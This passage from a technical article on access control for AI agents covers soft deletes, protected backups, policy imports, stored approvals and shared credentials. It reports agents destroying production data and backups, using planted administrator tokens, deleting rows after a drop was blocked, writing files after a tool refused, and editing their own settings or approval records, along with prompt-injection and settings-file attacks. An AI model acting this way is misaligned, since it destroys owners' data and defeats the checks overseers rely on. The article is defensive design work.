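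With default settings, agents destroyed or altered protected rows in 62 of 432 trials on Cassandra, and recovery reversed every loss. Cassandra takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table. On MySQL, the loss was permanent in 66 of 432 trials. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MySQL because the test setup had cleared its change log, which might have helped with recovery on a real server. The recovery test for Cassandra and ClickHouse also ran seconds after the mistake, which is the best case for an undo function with a time limit.

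The study also tried accounts with fewer permissions. On most systems these accounts could not drop or empty a whole table, but on all except Kafka they could still delete individual rows, documents or keys. In the disk-space task, agents that had tried and failed to drop or empty a table went on to delete rows from it in 6 of 36 paired trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. Kaya and colleagues found this pattern after the fact, and the models were much smaller than the one in the PocketOS case. Still, it shows that a platform gains little by blocking only the commands that drop or empty a table when agents can still delete its rows.

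In a database that keeps no history, deleting a row is already a purge because its effect is permanent. The platform therefore has to mark the row as pending deletion when an agent asks to delete it. The service that handles the agent's request uses a database account that has no permission to remove rows. Edited rows need a version history because an edit would otherwise permanently erase the earlier values.

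### Backups outside the agent's reach

A soft delete doesn't help if the database fails or somebody wipes the disk, so the platform also needs backups, but agents can delete those too. In the default-settings trials, 215 of the 392 permanent losses involved only a backup copy of the orders table. In 154 of them, the agent had been told to remove everything that wasn't on a list, and the list omitted the backup. In the other 61, it was freeing disk space. The original orders survived, so a company might not discover the problem until it needed the backup.

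A second case from 2026 shows how an agent can lose the backups without finding a stray token. On 26 February, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to move a website to AWS. He describes the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (under the byline alexeyondata), and Fortune (2026) also reported it. Grigorev used Terraform, a tool that creates and destroys cloud resources and lists them in a state file. The file was still on his old computer, so Terraform began creating duplicates of existing resources.

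Grigorev asked the agent to remove the duplicates and meanwhile copied the old state file across. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one and ran Terraform's destroy command, which deleted the live infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, a course platform, including its database and automated snapshots. AWS found a snapshot not visible in Grigorev's console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

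Grigorev saw the agent announce the command and let it run because he thought it would remove only the duplicates. The list of targets had just changed, so approving "destroy" meant little. Approval for a purge therefore has to name what will be purged. Grigorev has since turned on deletion protection, but notes that someone could still switch it off from the command line. If the agent's credential allows it to do so, the protection only adds a step before deletion.

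*M* doesn't show which backups survive a stolen or misused credential, so let *K*(*c*) be the set of copies that credential *c* can destroy, directly or by changing a setting. For every credential an agent can obtain, including those nobody meant it to have, at least one usable copy must lie outside *K*(*c*). *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) describes the PocketOS loss as a layered failure of this kind, in which the agent could reach a broad token and a single deletion could destroy both the production data and its backups. In the restricted part of the database study, agents saw a planted administrator credential in 106 trials and used it in 24. Two of those trials ended in permanent loss, including one in which the backup table was lost.

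Storing backups separately helps protect against data loss. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes vaults that hold backups independently of a volume, so that a customer can restore the data after losing the volume. But an agent can still destroy both the volume and its backups if its credential allows it to empty the vault. The hosting company can also delete a customer's data by mistake. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* describes how Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund that had kept backups elsewhere.

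Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* says that only offsite exports survive the deletion of a project or volume. But its worked example creates the storage for those exports inside the same project and suggests that the backup job also delete old copies. A safer backup job has a credential that can add new copies but can't overwrite or delete existing ones. Deleting backups, or shortening how long the platform keeps them, then requires the administrative path. The copies should be in another account, or with another provider, so that the project's own administrator credential can't remove them all.

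Somebody also has to test the backups. Grigorev now has an automated job that creates a new database from the previous night's backup and runs a query on it. When Kaya and colleagues applied scripted mistakes to four relational databases, the vendors' minimum backup arrangements recovered every protected row. On MySQL and MariaDB, however, an unauthorized administrator account created by one of the mistakes remained after the restoration.

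### Legal duties, costs and routine clean-up

A long recovery window could conflict with laws that require erasure. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, gives people a right in certain circumstances to have a company erase their data without undue delay. In the three-state design, the agent can move the person's records to pending deletion as soon as the request arrives, and an administrator can purge them early after checking the request. Restoring an old backup can bring the data back, so the company can keep a minimal list of erased record numbers and apply it again after every restoration, while the old backups expire on their normal schedule. How long the company may keep those backups is a legal question.

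Storing soft-deleted data often costs little. Railway charges $0.015 per gigabyte per month for the storage it suggests for exports. If an agent soft-deletes 100 gigabytes a day and the platform keeps everything for 30 days, the platform holds about 3,000 gigabytes at any time, which costs $45 a month. Fast production disks can cost much more. A soft delete that leaves the data in place also frees no space, which is a problem when a disk is nearly full. The platform should move pending data to cheaper storage, or the agent will be unable to finish a reasonable task without a purge.

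People who have to approve hundreds of harmless purges are likely to stop reading the requests, so an administrator can define a class of disposable data, such as files the agent created during the current task, and let the agent purge it without approval. The platform must label this data when it creates it, and must not rely on the agent to say what is disposable. In the database study, 23 of the 57 permanent losses on Valkey, a fast in-memory store, happened when agents ran commands meant for staging that emptied production. Every connection started in the production database, and the agents had not switched. A rule allowing agents to purge "staging" would not have prevented these losses if it relied on what the agent believed it was deleting.

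A person with the same token could have done the same damage. Abdelwahab argues that people know the difference between staging and production and stop to ask for help after a mistake, whereas agents tend to carry on. But people also delete the wrong volume, as a customer did on 13 April, and the API handled that request exactly as it later handled the agent's. Agents may make such errors more often because they work faster and may look for another credential when one fails, but these cases don't show how often either group makes them. The delay, the separate purge permission and the independent backups should therefore apply to every caller, including the administrator's own scripts.

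## Why is importing a policy a grant of authority?

A caller that can import a policy can replace the platform's access rules and give itself any permission a policy can grant, whatever else its token allows. The separate purge permission in the previous section would not protect anything if the agent could import a policy that let it purge.

### Effective authority

Suppose the records platform has five permissions: read, edit, create watcher, purge and import policy. Let *S* be the set of permissions that a caller holds now, and let *g*(*S*) be the permissions it could gain by making one change that *S* allows. To find everything the caller could eventually do, start with *S*₀ = *S* and repeat

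*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ∪ *g*(*S*ₖ)

until a round adds nothing new. The final set is the closure of *S* under the changes it allows. It is the caller's effective authority, written Eff(*S*). The calculation always ends, because the platform has only five permissions to add.

| Permissions the caller holds | What changes to the rules can add | Effective authority |
|---|---|---|
| Read, edit | Nothing | Read, edit |
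| Read, edit, import any policy | Create watcher, purge | All five |
| Read, edit, import policies that mention only read and edit | Nothing | Read, edit, limited import |
| Read, edit, on a platform that stores its policy as an editable record | Create watcher, purge, import policy | All five |

A caller with read and edit permissions normally has only those two, because neither lets it change the rules. If it also has unlimited permission to import policies, it can give itself all five permissions. Edit permission alone has the same effect if the policy is stored as a record the caller can edit.

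Banning a caller from changing its own permissions isn't enough, because it could give the purge permission to a second account it controls or to a watcher it created. The function *g* therefore has to count the permissions of every identity the caller can use.

Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. One token might allow an agent to write to the folder that holds the policy file, while another allows it to make the platform reload that file. Neither token alone is enough to change the active policy, but an agent with both can import any policy. In symbols, Eff(*A* ∪ *B*) can be larger than Eff(*A*) ∪ Eff(*B*). An administrator should therefore calculate Eff for the combined set of credentials an agent can reach, including stray ones like the PocketOS token.

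### The safety question

With five permissions, anyone can work out the closure by hand, but this becomes much harder when callers can also create new users and objects, each with its own permissions. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked whether a subject in a given system could ever acquire a particular right to an object, a question they called the safety problem.

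Their model uses the access matrix *M* from the first section. Langweg's *Information Security and Security Architecture* lists the model's six basic operations: entering or deleting a right in a cell, creating or deleting a subject, and creating or deleting an object. A command checks that certain rights are present in *M* and then performs one or more of these operations. For example, a command for sharing a file could check that the caller owns it and then enter "read" in a colleague's cell. The safety question is whether some sequence of commands, starting from the current *M*, can put the right *r* into *M*[*s*, *o*].

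Harrison and colleagues proved that this question is undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm answers it correctly for every system. *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result* (Rothstein, 2005) outlines the proof for students. The proof uses permissions to build a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. Each subject represents a cell, and the rights in the matrix record the symbols, the machine's position and its internal state. Each rule of the machine becomes a command, and when the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject. A chosen right appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches its final state, so an algorithm for the safety question could predict whether any program ever finishes. Turing had already proved that no algorithm can do that.

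Despite this result, the question can still be answered for particular systems. Harrison and colleagues showed that it is decidable in restricted cases, and O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, mentions a specific system from the same year for which it can be answered in time proportional to the system's size. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found an error in the 1976 proof about systems in which each command performs only one operation and supplied a corrected proof, but the general undecidability result still holds.

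If the records platform had a fixed list of callers and records, the question would be decidable, because *M* could take only a finite number of forms. Even so, with 20 callers, 1,000 records and five permissions, *M* has 100,000 yes-or-no entries and 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible forms. The question can be undecidable only if callers can keep creating subjects or objects without limit, and agents that create watchers, accounts and other agents come close to doing so.

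It is much easier to keep changes to *M* off the agent path. If no agent action can change *M*, the agent can acquire a right only if *M* already grants it, so a single lookup shows whether it can. Lee and Lee (2026) use this argument in *Subjects, Not Authors* for agents that draft data-sharing policies. They call their formal result "shallow by design" because it removes the operation that causes the difficulty.

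### Administrators with limited powers

Somebody still has to change the rules, and that person rarely needs the power to change all of them. In role-based access control, a company gives permissions to roles, such as support clerk, and gives roles to people. Administrative role-based access control adds rules about who may change those assignments. A well-known model, ARBAC97, has separate rules for giving roles to people, giving permissions to roles, and arranging roles in a hierarchy. A rule for giving roles to people specifies which administrators may use it, which roles they may give, and what condition a person must already meet to receive one.

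On the records platform, such a rule could let a support manager make any trained employee a support clerk, but not an auditor or an administrator. The manager's *g* then contains only what a clerk may do. If the manager could also add permissions to the clerk role, they could add purge and then assign themselves the role. The limits on assigning roles and on changing their permissions therefore have to be compatible, which the closure calculation can check.

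These models restrict people who hold administrative rights. Lee and Lee point out that ARBAC97 cannot describe a caller who lacks these rights but whose writing becomes the content of an administrator's decision.

### The authorship hazard

Writing access rules is tedious, so companies may well ask an agent to draft them for an administrator to read and import. The agent has no administrative rights, but its draft becomes the rules, possibly including rules about agents. Lee and Lee call this the authorship hazard. Like Hardy's compiler, the administrator uses their own authority on content that another party chose. That party may not be the agent, because an agent that examines a database before drafting can pick up instructions hidden in a column name or a sample value.

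Lee and Lee studied the hazard in dataspaces, where companies exchange data under negotiated agreements that software enforces. They argue that a policy may bind an agent, but an agent must never make a policy binding. The agent can submit a draft, but publishing it requires an approval record from a service that no agent can reach. This prevents the agent from publishing anything itself, though it can still influence what the approver publishes.

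The study's example is a certificate of origin, a trade document that states where goods were made. The policy sorts the certificate's fields into public facts, commercial quantities and identities. A sub-agent (an agent started by another agent) may read only public facts, and a separate rule hides identities from agents. A draft might reclassify one field, the consignee (the party receiving the goods).

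| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | Public facts only; hide identities | The same |
| Class of the consignee field | Identity | Public fact |
| Sub-agent asks for the consignee | Denied | Allowed |
| Fields that the hiding rule covers | Exporter, consignee, producer | Exporter, producer |

An access decision depends on the policy text, the classification and the request. A reviewer who compares the old policy text with the new one finds no difference, and the draft looks like a corrected label. The hiding rule also still works on the other two fields, so nothing appears broken.

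Lee and Lee tested 90 single edits to one agreement, evaluating 344,512 possible requests before and after each edit. Six edits changed only a classification, and all six changed who could read what. Moving an identity field to the public class, for example, allowed 80 requests that the original agreement had denied. A checker that compared only policy text missed all six edits, while one that also flagged every classification change necessarily caught them.

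The other 84 edits changed the policy text, and 69 of them changed access or weakened a duty, such as the duty to hide identities. The checker's rules flagged changes such as removing a prohibition or adding an agent to a permission. Read literally, those rules missed 33 of the 69 edits. Eighteen of the missed edits narrowed a prohibition without removing it, and four gave a permission to an organization, which the rule about agents did not mention. When Lee and Lee read the same rules as covering any relaxation, the checker missed none of the 69, but it also flagged all 15 edits that had no effect.

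These counts show that the problem is possible and mechanical, but not how often it occurs. One of the researchers constructed the edits and also wrote the evaluator and the checker. The researchers counted an edit as caught once the checker sent it for stricter review, so it remains unknown whether a busy reviewer would notice that "public fact" is the wrong label for a consignee.

Their proposed controls therefore concentrate on the review:

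- The approver sees each draft as a set of differences from the published version.
- Two people approve any change that widens access, and any change of classification in either direction.
- A central registry stores the classifications. When one changes, the system lists every agreement that depends on it for another review.
- Each approver may act on only a limited number of flagged drafts in a given period, so that a growing queue becomes visible before people start approving without reading.

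The extra reviews could be burdensome. In an earlier set of 380 drafts, flagging classification changes raised the share that needed stricter review from 36.8% to 71.1%, but most of those drafts were attacks. Lee and Lee estimate that if 99% of drafts were harmless and 2% of the harmless ones changed a classification, 2.8% of drafts would need stricter review, compared with 0.5% for a checker that reads only policy text. Both sets of figures use the literal reading of the rules, and the review burden of the broader reading has not been measured.

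### Approvals that become rules

People also change policies without thinking of it as administration. Many tools offer an "always allow" button when a coding agent asks permission to run a command. The user is looking at one command, but pressing the button stores a rule for later ones, which is in effect importing a one-line policy.

*When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how eight coding agents store such answers. Four turn an approval into a reusable rule, and the rules differ greatly in breadth. OpenCode stores the exact command, Codex the opening part of the command, Gemini CLI only the program's name, and Goose only the tool's name, such as "shell". The researchers ran a series of harmless tasks through the agents' approval systems to see how quickly these rules accumulate. After one task, Goose's rules covered every later action that would otherwise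 have required approval. Gemini CLI's rules covered 12% of such actions after one task and 84% after 64. After 64 tasks, Codex's rules covered 12% and OpenCode's 11%.

A second experiment used 508 prompt-injection attacks from AgentDojo, a public test set, on six models. A simulated permission system blocked any action with outside effects unless the current task needed it or an earlier approval covered it. With no earlier approvals, no attack succeeded. The researchers then added the approvals from 64 harmless tasks, which they had chosen without checking whether the tasks would help the attacks.

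| What an earlier approval covered | Attack success across the six models |
|---|---|
| Any use of the same tool | 0% to 35.1% |
| The same tool within a wider scope, such as one email domain | 0% to 11.6% |
| The same tool on exactly the same resource | 0% to 3.9% |
| Nothing beyond the current task | 0% |

Earlier approvals did not make the models more willing to do harm. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had the highest success rate, attempted the harmful action in 90% of cases without earlier approvals and in only 48% with them, but almost every attempt now ran without asking the user. Claude Sonnet 5 almost never attempted the action, so its success rate stayed at zero regardless of earlier approvals. The zero in the last row follows from the design, since every attack required an action outside the user's task. The drawback of this design is that the user must approve the same legitimate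 action again in each new task.

Zhang and colleagues then tested Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose on 55 cases in which something changed after the approval. In one case, a user approved running a script, and Goose stored permission for the whole shell tool. After the researchers added a harmless extra action to the script, Goose ran it without asking in all five repetitions. When they repeated the test without the stored permission, Goose asked again and the test setup denied the request. Across the three agents, stored approvals raised the attack success rate by an average of 24.9 percentage points. The Goose example assumes that a user would refuse the second request, and a user who approves everything would benefit less from being asked.

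A stricter match would not have helped with the altered script, because only the file that the command ran had changed. As with the consignee field, the rule's effect changed without any edit to its text.

In the study's Codex case, the tool saved an approval in the user's general settings without recording the project or the reason, so the rule also applied in other projects. A matching command in another project ran without a new approval request, in a mode that allowed a file write that Codex's sandbox (its restricted environment) would have blocked. The researchers tested these steps separately and did not carry out a complete attack. They informed the vendor before publication but report no fix.

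On the records platform, an "always allow" button on the agent path should create only rules within limits an administrator has set. The button should show the rule it will store, such as "edit any customer address until this task ends", because a user who sees only the current request cannot know what else they are approving.

### Settings files that grant permissions

Many agents read their permissions from files that other software can often write to. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. A user approves a skill once, and the approval carries over to later sessions. It remains valid even if somebody changes the skill's contents, because it is tied to the skill's identity and not to a particular version. A skill that can write files may be able to edit the agent's settings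 and approve its own later actions. This is the case in the first table where an edit permission grows into all five.

A code project can also carry settings. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws that the security company Check Point found in Claude Code. Each began with a settings file in a project a developer had downloaded.

| What the project's settings could do | When it happened | Reported | Fixed |
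|---|---|---|---|
| Run commands at start-up | After the user accepted a general trust prompt, with no further question | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 |
| Approve the project's own tool servers, which start by running commands | Before the user could answer the prompt | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 |
| Redirect the agent's traffic, including the user's API key | Before the user could answer the prompt | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 |

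Accounts of these flaws differ. Li and colleagues use one vulnerability number, CVE-2025-59536, for both the start-up commands and the tool servers, and write that the start-up commands ran before any prompt. Donenfeld and Vanunu, who report the discovery first-hand, saw the commands run only after the user had accepted the prompt, and use that number only for the tool-server flaw. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* also lists three separate flaws, and reports that Anthropic had fixed them all by version 2.0.65.

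The tool-server flaw is the clearest case of a policy approving itself, because the file that needed the user's approval also contained the setting that granted it. Anthropic fixed this by making those servers wait for the user's approval, but for the start-up commands it made the warning clearer. A user who accepts the warning still accepts whatever the project's settings contain, so the protection depends on someone reading them.

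Li and colleagues recommend making settings files read-only while the agent runs and requiring explicit confirmation for any change. They also suggest tying each approval to a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so that an altered skill needs a new approval. The equivalent on the records platform is to store the policy and the agent's permission settings where no credential on the agent path can write to them.

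### Importing a policy safely

Suppose the agent has drafted a policy that would let it edit delivery notes, and an administrator submits the file to admin.example.com. Some of the controls in the procedure below come from Lee and Lee, mainly the comparison of permissions and the second reviewer. The rest are ordinary engineering practice that their experiments did not test.

1. Signature and origin. The service checks a digital signature to establish who submitted the file and that nobody has altered it since. The list of accepted signing keys has to sit outside the policy, or an imported policy could add a key to approve the next import. A signature does not show that the contents are safe, because an administrator can sign a draft without understanding it.

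2. Schema check. The service confirms that the file has the expected structure and rejects any action, role or field name it doesn't recognize. If it ignored unknown names, a misspelt prohibition would silently disappear. It can also reject drafts that contain customer data, though such filters are easy to defeat. The filter in Lee and Lee's tests caught exact copies of a sensitive value in all five places they tried, but missed it in two of them when hyphens replaced the spaces.

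3. Difference in effective permissions. For each caller, the service calculates the closure under the old and new rules and shows the reviewer what the caller would gain, Eff(new) \ Eff(old), and what it would lose. The reviewer should see one gain here, permission for the agent to edit delivery notes. If the draft also gave the agent a right to import policies, the list would include purge and watcher creation too, even though the text mentioned neither.

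4. Test against recorded requests. The service runs last month's requests through both policies without carrying them out. Suppose that out of 100,000 requests, the new policy allows 1,200 that the old one denied, all of them edits to delivery notes, and denies three that the old one allowed. Those three might be a monthly report that the import would break. A log contains only what callers have tried, however, so it won't reveal a new permission that nobody has yet attempted to use. For a small policy, the service can generate every possible request instead. Lee and Lee combined seven requesters, eight purposes, two actions on whole documents or metadata, and six actions on 1,025 selections of fields, which gives 7 × 8 × (2 + 6 × 1,025) = 344,512.

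5. Second reviewer. A person who neither wrote nor submitted the draft approves it. They work from the calculated differences and the test results, because the agent's own summary of its draft may be wrong or may repeat something a stranger planted.

6. Versioned activation. Every policy has a version number, and the import specifies which version the reviewers compared it with. If somebody has activated another version since then, the service refuses the import, because the reviewers' comparison is out of date. The service also has to make every enforcement point use the new version.

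7. Rollback. The service keeps the previous policy, together with the classifications and role assignments that were in force, and can restore them all at once. The right to do this cannot depend on the active policy, since a faulty import might remove every administrator's access.

Two measurements by Lee and Lee show why activating a policy needs care. In tests with real dataspace software, a request that quoted an old offer received the provider's current policy, which was broader. In another test, a program saved time by reusing earlier access decisions. When it reused them for up to five seconds, it allowed access 99 times after the provider had revoked the agreement. At 30 seconds, it did so 591 times. Checking access again for every action prevented this but added about 20 milliseconds to each tool call, or one second over a 50-step task. A platform could keep stored decisions and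 clear them whenever it activates or restores a policy.

Restoring an old policy doesn't undo what callers did under the faulty one. It can't take back data they read or recover data they purged, and watchers they created may still be running. A rollback is also a policy import. If administrators withdrew the agent's access to payroll records last week, restoring a version from last month gives it back. The service can allow a quick return to the version that was active just before the import, but an older version should go through the whole procedure again.

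### What a comparison of policies misses

Even a careful comparison can miss information that affects access, such as classifications and group membership. If the policy lets "support staff" read complaints and somebody adds the agent to that group in the personnel system, the agent gains access without any import. A comparison should therefore cover everything that affects the decision, and changing a group or label that the policy uses should count as a control-plane action whenever it widens access beyond an administrator's limits.

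The same text can also have different effects in different software. A skill's author can list the tools the skill may use. Li and colleagues report that Claude Code applies this list when it authorizes tool use, but the Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents, doesn't read it. A reviewer who tests a skill in Claude Code could therefore approve a limit that doesn't exist on the company's live platform. The recorded-request test has to use the same version of the same policy engine as that platform.

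Approving an exact hash of a policy doesn't ensure that reviewers have seen what the software reads. Lee and Lee note that text on a screen can differ from the text a program processes, and that a policy's terms can be defined in a separate file. External links create a similar problem. Li and colleagues describe a test in which the security company Air Security distributed a skill that sent agents to a web page for instructions, then changed the page after the skill had passed review. The researchers gained control of more than 26,000 agents without changing the skill's own files or their hashes. An importer can avoid this by refusing policies that refer to outside material, or by storing a fixed copy of that material with each version.

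Finally, a comparison covers permissions only one request at a time. If an agent can already read customer records and an import lets it send email to any address, the comparison correctly reports one new permission, but the agent can now send the records out of the company. Lee and Lee's design does not solve this problem. A reviewer can catch simple combinations if an administrator has listed the pairs of rights that no single caller may hold, much like the limits that Zhu and Wang set for each task.

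## What goes wrong when agents and administrators share a path?

If an agent and an administrator share a path, one ordinary mistake can let the agent perform control-plane actions such as purging records or importing a policy. The mistake may be a misspelt permission, a forgotten check or a token left in a file. The usual protection is a role check, in which the service looks up the caller's role and refuses any action it does not allow. An agent and an administrator can share five things, and a role check deals well with only one of them.

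| What they share | What can go wrong | What an attacker or mistaken agent needs | Would a role check alone stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | The agent acts as an administrator, and the log can't show who acted | A token that the agent holds or can find | No, because the token carries the administrator's role |
| Session | The service takes the agent's request for the administrator's | A browser in which an administrator is signed in | No, for the same reason |
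| Endpoint | A request reaches an administrative function that has no proper check | An ordinary token, or sometimes only a network connection | Yes, if every function applies it correctly |
| Process | Code that handles an ordinary request uses or reveals an administrator's secrets | Some influence over what that code runs or reads | No, if the role permits the ordinary request |
| Approval channel | The agent approves its own request or influences the approver | Access to the stored approvals, or a second identity | No, because it doesn't establish who really approved what |

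### Shared credentials and sessions

A role check depends only on the role attached to the credential and the action requested, not on who sent the request. If a company gives its agent an administrator's token, no role check can let the administrator purge a record and refuse the same request from the agent. Any credential an agent can read is in effect shared with it, even if nobody handed it over deliberately. The PocketOS agent, for example, found its token in an unrelated file.

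A shared session causes the same problem even if the agent never sees a credential. In the browser-agent study, the service treated anything the agent submitted in a signed-in browser as the user's own request. An administrator who asks such an agent to summarize a support ticket also gives it access to every administrative function available in that browser.

Things can go wrong on a shared path without an attacker. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes the "helpful agent" as an inadvertent adversary. It makes valid requests and follows the available policies, but it may choose a powerful tool when a weaker one would do, or try another way after a refusal. If it has an administrator's token or session, all of those requests pass the role check.

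Sharing also makes the audit log less useful. If three administrators and two agents use one token and somebody purges a customer's file, the log can at best narrow the search to five callers. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source program that records agents' actions so that auditors can check them later. The program's own audit log used to export actions taken with a shared token as if the token were a named user. The log now records whether an identity came from a shared token, an individual credential or an outside login service, but it still can't show which person or agent used a shared token.

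The problem grows with the number of agents. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that when several agents share secrets, it is hard to limit each agent's permissions and trace its actions. *Agyn* (2026) describes a platform that gives every agent its own certificate when the agent starts. A gateway passes that identity with each request, so every service behind the gateway can identify the calling agent.

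### An exposed interface for agent tools

A role check at one endpoint gives no protection at another endpoint that offers the same functions. A flaw in Nginx UI, a website for managing the web server Nginx, is an example. Nginx UI also lets agents manage the server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools.

MITRE's *Nginx UI* (2026), the official record of the flaw (CVE-2026-33032), describes two endpoints for the agent tools. One required a login and checked the caller's network address against a list of permitted addresses. The other used only the list, which was empty by default, and the program treated an empty list as permission for everyone. Anyone who could reach that endpoint could restart the web server and create, change or delete its configuration files without logging in. The record gives the flaw a severity of 9.8 out of 10.

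Rapid7 (2026), a security company, cites a report from 13 April that attackers had begun to exploit the flaw. Accounts of the fix differ. According to MITRE's record, published on 30 March, versions up to 2.3.5 are affected and no patch was publicly available. Rapid7 dates the patch to 15 March and notes that the researcher who found the flaw considers version 2.3.4 safe. To avoid the uncertainty, it advises users to install version 2.3.6.

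Requiring a login at both endpoints would have prevented the attack. Even without the login, separation would have limited the damage. The agent tools included the functions that configure the server. If they had offered only ordinary functions, such as reading the server's status, the missing login check would have exposed only those.

Errico and colleagues cite research by the company Knostic that found more than 1,800 MCP servers on the public internet without authentication. The count does not show how many of those servers offered administrative functions. The first versions of the MCP standard had no authentication mechanism, and authentication remains optional.

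### How ordinary NovaFabric tokens became administrator tokens

NovaFabric's dashboard serves ordinary users and administrators from one web server. In version 0.107, the server has 214 routes, each a combination of an address and a type of request. A token's scope determines which routes the token can use. The "operate" scope includes everything "read" allows, and "admin" includes everything "operate" allows. A fourth scope, "audit", allows only ordinary reading and access to audit records. Before version 0.107, there were two ways a caller could gain the "admin" scope without anyone meaning to grant it.

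One problem was a bad default. The server stored a scope with each token and treated any token with an unrecognized scope as an administrator's. A misspelling, a capital letter or a stray space could therefore turn an agent's intended read-only token into an administrator token. The server did check roles, but the check used the mistaken administrator role. The agent's normal work would not reveal the mistake, because an administrator token can also read.

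An unrecognized scope now grants nothing, but a token record with no scope field is still treated as an old administrator token. This gives little extra access to an attacker who can edit the stored tokens, because that attacker could already set the scope to "admin". It matters more if a faulty import drops the field.

The other flaw involved policy code. NovaFabric uses a separate rules engine for some decisions, and callers could submit their own rules to see what decisions they would produce. This looks like reading and required only a read token. However, the rules were code, and the engine that ran them could access the server's secrets, including the server's own token. A caller could submit rules that retrieved that token, then use it to act as an administrator.

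In the previous section's notation, Eff({read}) included the administrator's permissions, although nobody had imported a policy. The engine was a confused deputy because it used the server's authority to run code the caller had chosen. The role check correctly found that the caller held a read token, but running a caller's code should not have been classed as reading.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes two repairs for this flaw. Submitting rules now requires an administrator token. The engine also starts without the server's environment settings or the functions that could read secrets or contact the network. If the server can't apply these restrictions, it denies the request without evaluating anything. Restricting the engine would still help if a developer later let read tokens submit rules again by mistake.

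A single table lists the scope each route needs, with 225 entries because it also covers optional routes. If a developer adds a route without listing it, the server denies access to everyone, including administrators. Before version 0.107, a request without a token could still reach an unlisted route, which might have had no login check of its own. An automated test also fails the build if any route is missing from the table.

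The test can confirm that every route has a scope, but not that the scope is correct. A route that runs a caller's code would pass if someone had marked it read-only. The table also excludes WebSocket connections, which stay open to carry continuous updates and have a separate check. This account comes from the software's author, who compared the description with the released code but presents no new experiments.

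### Shared processes on a developer's machine

A process is a running program and the memory, files and permissions the operating system gives it. NovaFabric's rules engine was a separate process, but it inherited the server's secrets. Coding agents have a similar problem on a larger scale because they usually run with all the permissions of the person who started them.

*Ring-0 by Default*, named after a processor's most privileged mode, checks current agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Only 11 carried over intact. Another 26 existed, but their protection depended on the model following an instruction or on a check that did not cover every route. Fourteen worked differently, and 65 were missing. Most of the missing mechanisms were protections, such as separate privilege levels, resource limits and logs that the logged program can't alter. Four of the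 11 intact mechanisms were protections, and all four act between the agent and the computer, not inside the agent.

Most of these verdicts come from reading documentation and source code, so the researchers also ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The experiments covered 25 mechanisms. They agreed with the analysis on 16, made it more precise on seven and changed the verdict on two, both from missing to present but weakly protected. Several results bear on shared processes:

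- Checks were in single tools. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder, even in the agent's most permissive mode, but the rule belonged to that tool and not to the whole agent. In all five runs with a real model, the agent still wrote the file, in four of them after the file tool had refused.
- Agents could write to their own settings. All three could do so in their most permissive mode, and Gemini CLI also could in a mode meant for file edits. The researchers showed that the files were writable, not that the agents went on to use the changed settings.
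- Sub-agents inherited permissions. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could. Giving a task to a sub-agent therefore did not reduce the authority behind it.
- Secrets were readable by other processes of the same user. The researchers asked each agent for such a secret five times. Codex CLI revealed it every time and Claude Code all but once, while Gemini CLI always masked it.
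- Saved sessions were trusted. When the agents resumed a session, all three accepted a planted record as a message from the user, in eight of eight runs each. Claude Code and Codex CLI could also rewrite their own transcripts in the most permissive mode, so a transcript is weak evidence of what an agent did.

The experiments used one model and specific product versions, and ran without an interactive screen. They tested whether a boundary held but didn't measure how often an attack would succeed, and several results apply only when the user has relaxed the agent's limits. But *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), a separate study, also finds that current agents offer only limited control over privileges and rarely offer detailed permissions for each tool or skill.

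These results matter to the records platform because an administrator may also use a coding agent. If the administrator keeps a token for admin.example.com in the settings of a program that runs under the same user account as the agent, the agent can read that token and use it to pass even perfect role checks. *Agyn* avoids this by placing secrets only in the container that needs them, usually the one that runs a tool, and never in the container where the agent runs.

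### Shared approval channels

An approval protects against an agent only if the agent can't grant it itself. Codex CLI can use a second model to review actions and decide whether to allow them. According to *Ring-0 by Default*, the tool stored the reviewer's verdict in a file that the agent could write to, and the reviewer's input included the agent's justification for the action.

Codex CLI's reviewer did fail safely. When the researchers replayed five kinds of faulty reply, such as an empty answer or a dropped connection, it blocked the action every time, as did a similar monitor in Claude Code. With a working model, Codex CLI's reviewer approved all 30 harmless actions, and Claude Code's monitor approved 14 of 15. The researchers did not look for text that would get either one to approve a harmful action, so these results don't show how well they would resist an agent that had read a misleading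 document.

NovaFabric had a related flaw in its two-person approval for changing a protected label. One person was supposed to propose the change and another to approve it, but the program created a signing key for any name it had not seen before, so one person could fill both roles by giving a second name. An agent with access to those commands could presumably have done the same. Since version 0.107, both keys must already exist, and an operator must have assigned each one to a known identity. The program compares the keys as well as the names.

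A role check would have confirmed that the proposer and the approver each had the correct role, but it would not have detected that they were the same person. Role checks also can't verify whether an approver saw the real request or only the agent's description of it.

### When agents exhaust a shared service

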